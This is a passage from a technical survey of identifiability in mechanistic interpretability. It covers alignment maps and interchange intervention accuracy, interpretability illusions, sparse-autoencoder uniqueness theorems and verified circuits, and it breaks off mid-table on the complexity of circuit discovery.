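A map can exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues also trained different kinds of maps. They compared swapping individual neurons, rotations, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks. They measured IIA on examples not used for training.

Their first network solved a version of the shapes task with vectors instead of shapes. With rotations, IIA for the two-variable algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer represents Y₁ and Y₂ separately there. But IIA was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

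They also compared two algorithms that always give the same answer, related in the same way as the two spam filters. One computes "(*p* and *q*) or (*q* and *r*)", and the other computes "*q* and (*p* or *r*)", where *p*, *q* and *r* are each a comparison between two vectors. With rotations, the second algorithm had a higher IIA, and the first algorithm's IIA fell to about 50% in later layers. With non-linear maps, both scored almost perfectly.

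For language models, they used the IOI task and an algorithm with a single intermediate variable, which records whether the sentence has the pattern "A and B ... A gave to B" or "A and B ... B gave to A". They tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The maps also matched the algorithm to the two smaller models after full training, although less accurately.

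These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model that fails the task can still have an IIA of 100% because the map, rather than the model, solves the task. The random model retains the sentence, so the map can extract the pattern from it and produce activations that lead to the right name.

Using the same sentence as the base and the source reveals this. The swap then changes nothing, so the model gives its own answer, which is often wrong. A model that is often wrong can therefore get a perfect score only if the test includes few or none of these swaps. Sutter and colleagues report each model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA, which serves the same purpose.

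Non-linear maps sometimes failed. One algorithm for the shapes task copies the first object to an intermediate variable, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but the maps in the experiment were probably too small to learn it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 examples, it matched over 99% of them, but a map trained on the full 1.28 million matched at most 55% of its training data.

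### Restricting the map to rotations

One response is to allow only rotations, which cannot hold an arbitrary lookup table. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem's problem doesn't arise for linear maps. In their experiments on the 410-million-parameter model, IIA with rotations rose as the model learned the task, while IIA with an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect from the start of training. But IIA with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so rotations may also learn part of the task.

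This restriction is justified only if networks represent the relevant variables linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a rotation will miss it, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that it is absent. When IIA drops in the third layer with rotations but not with non-linear maps, we can't tell whether the network now stores the variable non-linearly or the non-linear map has created it.

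Researchers disagree about how often variables are stored non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite findings that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. But a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate a plane, so a linear map can sometimes capture a curved arrangement.

Geiger and colleagues argue against building linearity into the theory, because doing so might rule out meaningful structures. They would treat each choice of features as a hypothesis to test by experiment. But an interchange intervention can't test anything without an alignment map, so whoever runs the experiment has already assumed something about how the network stores information.

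Rotations also don't guarantee a unique answer. Suppose a network computes XOR with two hidden neurons, *u* = "*a* or *b*" and *v* = "*a* and *b*", and outputs 1 if *u* − *v* is above zero. One algorithm has separate variables for *u* and *v* and combines them in the last step. Matching each variable to its neuron gives an IIA of 100%.

Another algorithm has one variable, the XOR of the inputs, and its last step just copies it. A 45-degree rotation makes *u* − *v* a coordinate, up to scale, and swapping this coordinate always produces the source's answer, so the IIA is again 100%. The two accounts differ on whether the hidden layer has already computed XOR or only the values needed to compute it. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings for one XOR network, which also shows that limiting the maps is not enough.

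### Can a patch work through a dormant pathway?

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that patching a direction or a larger subspace of activations, as DAS does, can create an "interpretability illusion". According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, this happens when the patch changes behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended feature.

A made-up network with three neurons shows how this can happen. Neurons 1 and 3 both store a feature that is either −1 or 1, but no later component uses neuron 1. Neuron 2 is always 0 on real inputs. The output is *n*₃ + 2*n*₂, so it would change if neuron 2 did.

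Now we patch the direction halfway between neurons 1 and 2. This copies the sum *n*₁ + *n*₂ from the source and keeps the difference *n*₁ − *n*₂ from the base.

| | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *n*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base after the patch | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The patch changes the output to the source's value, and the reverse patch works too, so this direction has an IIA of 100%. But we could delete neurons 1 and 2 without changing the output on any real input, because neuron 3 alone produces it. The patch works only by activating neuron 2, which is otherwise dormant. DAS could easily find this direction, because it looks for any rotation that produces the right outputs.

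Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating patches and are not a fundamental flaw in the method. They also argued that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causation. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.

The three-neuron network shows why the definition matters. If we describe it by its neurons, neuron 1 has no effect and neuron 2 is inactive. If we instead use their sum, *s* = *n*₁ + *n*₂, and difference, *d* = *n*₁ − *n*₂, both affect the output, because *n*₂ = (*s* − *d*)/2, and their effects cancel on real inputs. Both descriptions are mathematically correct. Neurons may seem the more natural choice in this network, but a transformer's residual stream has no preferred axes.

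It helps to check whether real inputs ever produce the patched activations. If they don't, that is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. In the example, *n*₂ is never 1 on a real input, and the construction in the theorem also depends on activations that never occur naturally. However, a legitimate swap can produce new combinations too. In the XOR network, taking *u* and *v* from different sources can give *u* = 0 and *v* = 1, which no input produces, even though the algorithm describes the network correctly.

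### Testing the map on new inputs

The theorem's map is an extreme case of overfitting, so another response is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main IOI experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested on new sentences, but these could reuse names from training. When they tested on different names, they no longer found a good match for the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100%, and rotations scored reasonably well.

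This is good evidence that the random model's perfect score came from memorised names, and that the trained model contains something more general. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a philosophical reason to focus on generalisation. On its account, a network implements an algorithm if the two match under some translation, because the match lets us control the network as the algorithm predicts. According to the paper, if we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour, it is hard to see what more we could ask of a causal explanation.

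On this view, the intuition that a network doesn't "really" run an algorithm comes from wanting the explanation to cover new cases. For example, we might credit a child with the shapes algorithm after a few successful trials. If the child then failed with other objects, we would conclude that the trials had not tested the general ability.

Testing on new inputs rules out many trivial matches but doesn't narrow the candidates to one algorithm. The two algorithms built from *p*, *q* and *r* both scored almost perfectly on inputs that the maps had not seen. They give the same answer on every input, so the network's ordinary behaviour on new inputs can't distinguish them. New inputs can only reveal that a map fails to transfer, and maps for both algorithms may transfer.

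The result also depends on how different the new inputs are. New sentences with familiar names did not expose the random model, but new names did. Nobody has shown which changes would expose every trivial match.

### Charging for the map's complexity

A third response is to prefer the algorithm that needs the simplest map. In the 410-million-parameter model, a good match required less complex maps as training continued. At the start, the eight-layer map gave an almost perfect match. Later, one- and two-layer maps reached 100%, and in the fully trained model even rotations came close. The model starts to do the task at around step 3,000, so the complexity of the map seems to reflect something about what the model has learned.

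It is less clear how to turn this into a rule. If one algorithm scores 94% with a rotation and another scores 99% with a two-layer map, we need to know how much extra accuracy justifies the extra layer. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an older debate about *probes*, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe may compute the property itself, even if the network never uses it. Researchers proposed subtracting what a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring the length of the shortest description, but they never agreed on one.

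As with circuit searches, a copy of the network with random weights is a useful control. If the same kind of map scores much lower on that copy, training has probably made the variable easier to find. But this comparison tests only one algorithm at a time, and several algorithms may pass.

Even an agreed penalty for complexity would not always settle which account to choose. In the XOR network, one account uses the neurons and the other uses a 45-degree rotation of them. Calling the neurons simpler assumes that they are the natural units, which is often false in trained networks. The three-neuron illusion also needs only a rotation and works on every input, so none of the three responses would rule it out.

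### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying what it is. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

This principle needs a limit on what counts as implementing an algorithm. If we allowed every alignment map, any network that met the theorem's assumptions would implement every algorithm for its task, and all those algorithms would be equivalent. Sun and Toneva avoid this kind of result by tying each interpretation to a chosen level of detail.

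Their method creates variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm the same. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of activations into the other. In each of *n* rounds, the method makes this comparison once for each network and adds 1 to a total *s* whenever the variant is at least as close. The final score is called *congruity*:

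congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If the two networks are as similar to each other as to their own variants, each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so the total *s* is about *n* and congruity is near 1. If each network is always more similar to its own variants than to the other network, *s* is 2*n* and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand and made 100 transformers for each, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between those with different sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between those that sort and those that count.

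They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the IOI task. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit and that Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. Two cross-family pairs scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not explain. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one.

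The test with known algorithms is encouraging because the score distinguished the algorithms despite differences in architecture. The IOI result is weaker evidence because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations less similar even if both ran the same algorithm.

The method also depends on the circuit being right. If the circuit omits a component that the algorithm uses, changing that component may create a variant that runs a different algorithm. And the variants that Sun and Toneva can make from one network are a small sample of the networks that could implement its algorithm.

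Congruity needs no map from activations to an algorithm's variables, so nobody can inflate it by choosing a convenient map. But it compares two networks and does not identify what either computes. Two copies of the spam filter would have high congruity, and an investigator would still not know whether they compute M or compute P and Q.

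## Which extra assumptions would make a mechanism identifiable?

An interchange intervention can only test an algorithm that somebody has proposed. *Causal representation learning* instead studies which assumptions about the hidden variables would let us determine them from the recordings. Even with such assumptions, we can't recover the variables exactly, because reordering them or changing their units changes nothing we can observe. In most cases the best possible result is recovery "up to order and scale".

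### Why independence is not enough

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) assumes that each recording **x** is a mixture of hidden variables **s** that are statistically independent of one another. In the linear case, **x** = A**s** for some unknown matrix A. Suppose there are two hidden variables, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. We can define two new ones:

*t*₁ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and *t*₂ = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2

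The rotated variables *t*₁ and *t*₂ are also independent and have the same distribution as *s*₁ and *s*₂, so either pair fits the recordings equally well. But the two pairs describe each case differently. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are both 1, then *t*₁ is 1.41 and *t*₂ is 0. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that any other rotation works too, because rotation doesn't change the pair's joint distribution.

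Other distributions don't have this symmetry. Suppose *s*₁ and *s*₂ are coin flips worth 1 or −1. Then *t*₁ is 0 whenever the coins differ, and *t*₂ is 0 whenever they match, so knowing one gives information about the other and they aren't independent. In the linear case, ICA therefore recovers independent variables up to order and scale as long as they are not normally distributed.

That fix fails if the mixing can be non-linear. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed how to construct, from any two variables, a function of both that is independent of the first, a result that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) summarises. For example, we could describe people by their height and by how their weight ranks among people of the same height. The rank is independent of height, because at every height half the people are above the median. But we could also use weight and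 how someone's height ranks among people of the same weight. The two variables in each pair are independent and together contain all the information about height and weight, so we can't use independence to tell which pair is the real one. There are infinitely many such solutions, and *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) notes that they are not trivially related.

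Additional information about each data point can restore identifiability. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) use an extra observed variable, such as the time of recording. They assume that the hidden variables are independent at each value of this variable and that their distributions change enough from one value to another. A false solution might give independent variables at one time but not at every time. Under these assumptions, the hidden variables can be recovered up to their order and a separate reversible transformation of each one.

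Language model researchers usually avoid the non-linear problem by assuming that activations are linear mixtures of features. But basic ICA also assumes as many hidden variables as measured ones, and a network in superposition has more features than dimensions, so researchers need another assumption, usually sparsity.

### When is a sparse dictionary unique?

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (1, 1) could come from the first two features, each at strength 1, or from the third at strength 1.41. If we assume that only one feature can be active at a time, it must be the third, but if two can be active, we can't tell which combination produced the activation.

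An activation has only one description with at most *k* active features if every set of 2*k* feature directions is linearly independent. Two different descriptions of the same activation would differ by a combination of at most 2*k* directions that sums to zero, which linear independence rules out. Theorems often use a stronger condition, the *restricted isometry property*, which requires small sets of directions to be nearly orthogonal.

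These conditions make the features of each activation unique once we know the dictionary. To make the dictionary itself unique, the data must also be varied enough. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the researchers assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most *K* features from a true dictionary, that a version of the restricted isometry property holds, and that every combination of *K* features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths. They then prove that, apart from reordering, no other well-behaved dictionary of the same size can fit exactly with at most *K* features per input. A smaller dictionary can fit exactly only if it uses at least twice as many features on some inputs, and no dictionary of any size can do so with a limit below *K*. (Scale is not an issue because every direction has length 1.)

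For example, someone who sees a tree by a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair. But to describe a tree alone, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", which is no shorter than having separate words for each.

Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every feature, so the researchers also prove a result about small ones. A dictionary with *m* entries that comes close enough to the best possible fit will recover a feature if that feature is common compared with the total frequency of all features outside the *m* most common. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is only guaranteed to recover about ten times as many features, although simulations recovered far more than the guarantee.

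#### Sparse autoencoders can still fail

A unique answer is useful only if training finds it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified autoencoder whose encoder and decoder share their weights. In one example, the first of three features has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. If the features' strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two mostly cancel, leaving activations of 0.5 and 0.2. The autoencoder gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weak and the third looks absent.

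Cui and colleagues prove that, as the probability of any feature being active approaches zero, this kind of autoencoder recovers the features exactly and the solution is unique up to order. In that limit, two features are almost never active together, so they don't interfere. The GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier are far from this limit, with roughly 40 active features per token. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves identifiability under a weaker limit on the number of active features, if the features' directions are almost at right angles. Its method doesn't require knowing how many features there are, but it recovers only the smallest set that explains the data.

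*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is an equally accurate one that uses the same dictionary but activates different features on some inputs. It also proves that if the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations of features that occur in the data, and those combinations are varied enough, two autoencoders with low reconstruction error must have nearly the same dictionary and active features, up to order and sign. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the error does.

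To test this, they changed a standard autoencoder in three steps. They first allowed negative feature strengths, then added a penalty that encourages the isometry property, and then replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps. They trained each version several times with different seeds, on artificial data made from 4,096 known directions and on activations from Pythia-160M. The table shows how closely pairs of runs agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

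| Autoencoder | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active features | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With isometry penalty too | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder too | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The final version was almost perfectly stable on the artificial data. On Pythia, it was slightly less stable than the standard version, although it had the lowest error of the four versions there. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is training, not the encoder's design. But the artificial data were built as sparse sums of fixed directions, and Pythia's activations may not have that structure. The final version's error was also much higher on Pythia (0.148, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data), so it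 was much further from meeting the theorem's requirement of low error.

### Concepts that change separately

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies sparsity to differences between texts. A *sparse shift autoencoder* receives pairs of texts, subtracts one text's activations from the other's, and represents the difference using as few changed concepts as possible. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" involve five concepts each, but only three change, and nobody has to label which ones.

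Subtraction removes every concept that stays the same within all the pairs. The method therefore needs only as many dimensions as there are changing concepts, even if the model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. The guarantee depends on four assumptions:

1. The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. No combination of changes in the concepts leaves the activations unchanged.
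3. The changes are varied enough that no concept's change is always a fixed combination of the others'.
4. For each changing concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes to every other changing concept. The sizes of the changes also have to vary continuously.

The first three assumptions are enough to recover the changes up to an invertible linear transformation, which may still mix the concepts. Adding the fourth, and limiting the average number of changes to its true value, recovers the changes up to order and scale. No concept has to change alone. For example, with three concepts, it is enough if two change in each pair and every combination of two occurs.

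The table shows why sparsity separates the concepts. The second column lists made-up changes in sentiment and topic, and the third gives the same changes as their sum and difference.

| Pair of texts | Sentiment, topic | Sum, difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 3 | 3, −3 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |

The true concepts need four non-zero numbers for these pairs and the mixed ones need six, so an autoencoder that minimises the number of changes will learn the true ones.

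#### When two concepts always change together

Suppose that all the pairs are like the third. Both descriptions then need two numbers per pair, so sparsity doesn't favor either. If topic also always changes by half as much as sentiment, a single combined variable can describe every pair, and the autoencoder will use that instead. In their later position paper, Joshi and colleagues also use sentiment and topic to argue that the method will not recover either concept separately if the two always change together in the data. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. The investigator would need texts in which one concept changes and the other doesn't.

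#### Results in language models

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. They matched the learned variables with labelled concepts and measured the correlation, where 1 means perfect recovery. The table compares their method with a published sparse autoencoder for the same model and with a probe trained on the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder | Probe with labels |
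|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changed per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Two concepts, up to two changed per pair | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Truthfulness questions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method's advantage was largest on word pairs the researchers had constructed to vary one concept at a time. On refusal, it barely outperformed the ordinary autoencoder, although the probe's score shows the information was available in the activations. Joshi and colleagues present these results as preliminary support for the theory and don't claim their method is better in general.

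The experiments also depart from the theorem's assumption that the number of changing concepts is known. For the language models, Joshi and colleagues gave the autoencoder as many variables as the activations have dimensions. In a separate test, using more variables than concepts made recovery substantially worse but steering more accurate, so good control over a model's output does not prove that the variables are the right ones.

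### Interventions on the hidden variables

Interventions can also resolve the ambiguity in the Gaussian example. Suppose someone fixes *s*₁ at 0 without telling us which variable they fixed. Under the correct description, one variable stops varying and the other behaves as before. Under the rotated description, *t*₁ and *t*₂ both change, and each becomes the negative of the other. If we know the intervention affected only one variable, we can reject the rotated description.

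Simon Buchholz and colleagues proved a general version in 2023. They assume that the hidden variables influence one another linearly, with normally distributed noise, but the function that produces the recordings from those variables can be almost any reversible one. Intervening once on each hidden variable, so that its usual causes no longer affect it, is then enough to recover the variables up to order and scale. The investigator doesn't need to know which variable each intervention targeted.

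The theorem requires interventions that each affect one *hidden* variable. We can set any activation in a neural network, but setting one neuron may change many features at once. To set a single feature, the investigator must already know its direction, which the theorem was supposed to provide. Editing the input, for example by changing a review from positive to negative, avoids this circularity. However, that intervenes on a concept in the text, and the network may not have an internal variable for that concept.

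### Discovering an algorithm without a candidate

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to recover a whole high-level algorithm from a network's activations. Their main assumption is that neurons influence each other only through a small number of hidden *factors*. They call this a low-rank assumption because the table of which neurons influence which can then be split into two smaller tables, one showing which neurons feed each factor and the other showing which neurons each factor feeds.

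The paper proves that the factors form a causal abstraction of the neurons, so setting neurons to chosen values corresponds to an intervention on the factors. This alone doesn't make the factors unique, since we could split one factor into two without changing any neuron. The paper therefore also assumes that each factor has *anchors*: at least one neuron that feeds only that factor, and at least one that receives input only from it.

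For example, suppose neuron *a* feeds only factor 1, *b* feeds only factor 2, and *c* feeds both. Factor 1 feeds neurons *d* and *f*, and factor 2 feeds *e* and *f*.

| | Influences *d* | Influences *e* | Influences *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | no | yes |
| *b* | no | yes | yes |
| *c* | yes | yes | yes |

We can infer the factors from this table, although it doesn't list them. The rows for *a* and *b* show what each factor influences, and the row for *c* combines the two. Similarly, the columns for *d* and *e* show what feeds each factor.

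Under the guarantee, the pattern of connections between neurons and factors is unique up to the order of the factors. The factors' values are recoverable only up to an arbitrary reversible transformation, or up to scale and zero point if each factor is a linear function of the neurons that feed it. Identifying the connections also assumes that investigators can learn which neurons influence which. This relies on causal discovery's faithfulness assumption, which networks without random noise violate, as explained earlier. Exact anchors are also unlikely in a fully connected network, where every neuron normally has some effect on every neuron in the next layer, so the investigator would have to ignore weak connections.

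The learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones on artificial systems that met the assumptions closely enough for recovery up to scale. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6, and fitted three factors to the 96 hidden neurons of each. They expected the factors to correspond to divisibility by 2, by 3 and by 6. On a measure that allows for non-linear relations, the factors scored 0.72 for these concepts and 0.07 for controls such as divisibility by 7.

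One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2, but the match for divisibility by 3 was much weaker. The networks may use another method for that step, or the search may have missed the step, and we can't determine which from the scores. Saulus and colleagues had to choose the number of factors in advance, and they leave it to future work to test whether changing the factors controls the network's output.

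### The outputs can determine the weights

Some theorems show that a network's outputs alone can determine all its weights, except for the scaling and order of its neurons. For example, the function *y* = 3 × ReLU(*x* − 1) is flat up to *x* = 1 and then rises with a slope of 3. The bend shows where the neuron switches on, and the change in slope shows the product of its input and output weights. The two weights can't be determined separately, because ReLU(3*x* − 3) is the same function. With several neurons, each normally adds its own bend, and reordering them within the layer doesn't change the output.

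Bends can also cancel. Both ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) and ReLU(*x* − 5) − ReLU(5 − *x*) + 5 equal *x*, so nobody can tell from the outputs whether the neurons switch at 0 or at 5. The theorems therefore need conditions that exclude such cases. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020), Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert constructed, for every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output, a network whose function fixes all its weights, up to reordering neurons and rescaling their inputs and outputs. The same year, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed that one can often recover a deep ReLU network's weights in practice by locating its bends.

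These results matter to someone who can only query a model, but interpretability researchers usually have the weights already. Méloux and colleagues found about 45,500 circuit interpretations of an XOR network whose weights they knew. The weights determine which multiplications the network performs, but not how to group them into meaningful steps. The theorems also don't apply directly to transformers, where rotating the residual stream along with the matrices that use it changes the weights but not the behaviour.

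### Do language models meet the assumptions?

Linearity is hard to test separately from sparsity. The five-step encoder of Nelson and colleagues reconstructed artificial data almost perfectly when the data were sums of 40 directions from a dictionary of 4,096, but it left a substantial error on Pythia's activations with the same settings. The error may mean that those activations involve more features or some non-linear structure, or that training failed to find the right dictionary. The circular and helical features from the previous section also suggest that "one concept, one direction" is at best incomplete. Joshi and colleagues used the final layer because the theoretical case for linearity is strongest there, but a mechanism usually spans many layers.

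The best evidence for a stable sparse dictionary comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which tested its predictions by training dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26–59% of their features, while principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, shared at most 15%. Larger dictionaries also separated meanings that smaller ones had merged. For example, one feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which had separate features in the largest dictionary.

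We should expect this if the models have a fixed set of underlying features. But many features still had no match, and a match doesn't show that the model uses the feature. The result also depends on choosing the right sparsity. A feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries and recovered in larger ones, but this dip disappeared when the researchers allowed more active features in the smaller dictionaries.

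Features in language models are not independent. In the largest dictionary for one model, the researchers found 114,762 pairs in which one feature appeared to be a special case of another, such as potatoes and food. Such pairs conflict with the condition that Nelson and colleagues place on the data, because two texts that share the potato feature will always share the food feature too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a weaker guarantee for such hierarchies, which covers when each feature is active but not its direction. The potato direction could include or omit part of the food direction, so ablating "the potato feature" could have different effects in two equally good dictionaries.

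The features' directions don't naturally approach right angles either. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, found that directions in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B overlapped most when training included no penalty for overlap. Adding a penalty reduced the overlap without significantly lowering accuracy on maths problems. But they also fine-tuned the language model around the new dictionary, so the result doesn't show that the original model met the condition. The method may still be a good way to build models that are easier to explain.

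The requirement for varied data is the hardest to satisfy in full. If 40 of 4,096 features are active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible combinations, and no dataset could contain them all. Sparse shift autoencoders have much milder conditions. For named concepts such as sentiment and topic, an investigator can write texts that change one without the other, but nobody can check whether the data ever change an undiscovered feature separately from the rest.

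## What can be proved about a circuit?

The theorems in the previous section depend on assumptions about a network's features that nobody can fully check. Researchers can also prove claims about a particular trained network directly from its weights. These proofs need weaker assumptions, but each proves a narrow claim, and none shows that a circuit is the only correct explanation.

### Agreement on a whole region of inputs

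Circuit studies usually compare a circuit with the full network on a sample of inputs. Suppose a network computes ReLU(*x*) + 0.1 × ReLU(*x* − 1) and the proposed circuit is just ReLU(*x*). If all the test inputs lie between 0 and 1, the circuit matches the network exactly. But we can prove that the largest difference between the two for *x* between 0 and 2 is 0.1, so over that range the circuit is acceptable if we tolerate a difference of 0.2 but not if we tolerate only 0.05.

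Programs called *neural network verifiers* prove limits of this kind for larger networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, join a network and a candidate circuit into one larger network, then ask a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay close. They certify two properties:

- *Input robustness*: with everything outside the circuit fixed at a constant such as zero, the circuit stays within the tolerance for every input in a region.
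- *Patching robustness*: on certain reference inputs, the circuit stays within the tolerance whichever input in the region supplies the values outside the circuit.

Patching robustness partly answers the objection that a circuit's score depends on the choice of ablation, since it covers infinitely many replacement values at once. However, those values all come from inputs in the chosen region.

Hadad and colleagues tested four small image networks. For each circuit, the region contained three images and every image that differed only slightly from one of them. Their search went through the network's neurons or filters and removed each one if the remaining circuit still passed verification. They compared this with an ordinary search that checked only the three images.

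| Network's task | Components | Ordinary circuit: average size | Ordinary circuits that passed verification | Verified circuit: average size | Average time to find a verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

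In a similar test of patching robustness, only 33–63% of the circuits found with zero or average values passed. Many ordinary circuits therefore stop matching the network after almost invisible changes to the image.

How bad this is depends on what counts as matching. For the digits, a circuit matched if its logit for the right answer stayed within 2 of the full network's. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the right answer to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits passed.

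The size of the verified circuit also depends on the size of the input region. When each pixel of the digit images could vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average verified circuit grew from 16 of 31 neurons to 29. A certificate for a wide region may therefore require a circuit so large that it explains very little.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four meanings of "minimal". We can illustrate them with a version of their example. A network receives two bits, *a* and *b*, and has six parts. P1 outputs *b*, P2 and P3 each output *a*, P4 and P5 each output the XOR of *a* and *b*, and P6 always outputs 0. The network combines all six outputs by XOR. P2 cancels P3 and P4 cancels P5, so the network always outputs *b*.

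| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | All six parts (P1 matters but P6 doesn't) |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | P1, P2 and P3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | P2 and P4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | P1 |

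The circuit of P1, P2 and P3 isn't subset-minimal because removing P2 and P3 together leaves P1, which works alone.

Subset-minimality doesn't make a circuit unique. Five circuits in this network are subset-minimal: P1 alone, and the four pairs that combine P2 or P3 with P4 or P5. P1 works by copying *b*, while each pair recovers *b* from *a* and the XOR. Even the smallest circuit may not be unique. In the two-of-three network from an earlier section, three pairs tie for smallest.

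A test is *monotonic* if adding parts to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. With a monotonic test, removing parts one at a time is guaranteed to end at a subset-minimal circuit. The test on the XOR network is not monotonic, because P1 passes but P1 and P2 together fail.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotonic if three conditions hold. The circuit must pass the input and patching tests together, the patching region must contain the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs in the patching region must also occur on some single input. This last condition is very demanding. It fails, for example, if one neuron copies another, because a mixture can give the two neurons different values but no single input can. When the condition fails, a verified circuit still matches the network on the region, but it may not be subset-minimal.

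For monotonic tests, *blocking sets* also give a provable lower limit on a circuit's size. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the network fail the test. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, and the smallest selection that does so is the smallest working circuit. In the two-of-three network, every pair of components is a blocking set, so a circuit needs at least two components. Together, the blocking sets include all three components, including the one that any given smallest circuit leaves out.

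Hadad and colleagues searched the digit network for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gave them a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs, the circuit they had found matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists, provided the test is monotonic.

### Why exhaustive certification is hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computation needed to answer questions about circuits grows with the size of the network. They treated each neuron of a multi-layer perceptron as a component and counted a circuit as working if it produces the same output as the full network when all other neurons are set to zero.

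| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
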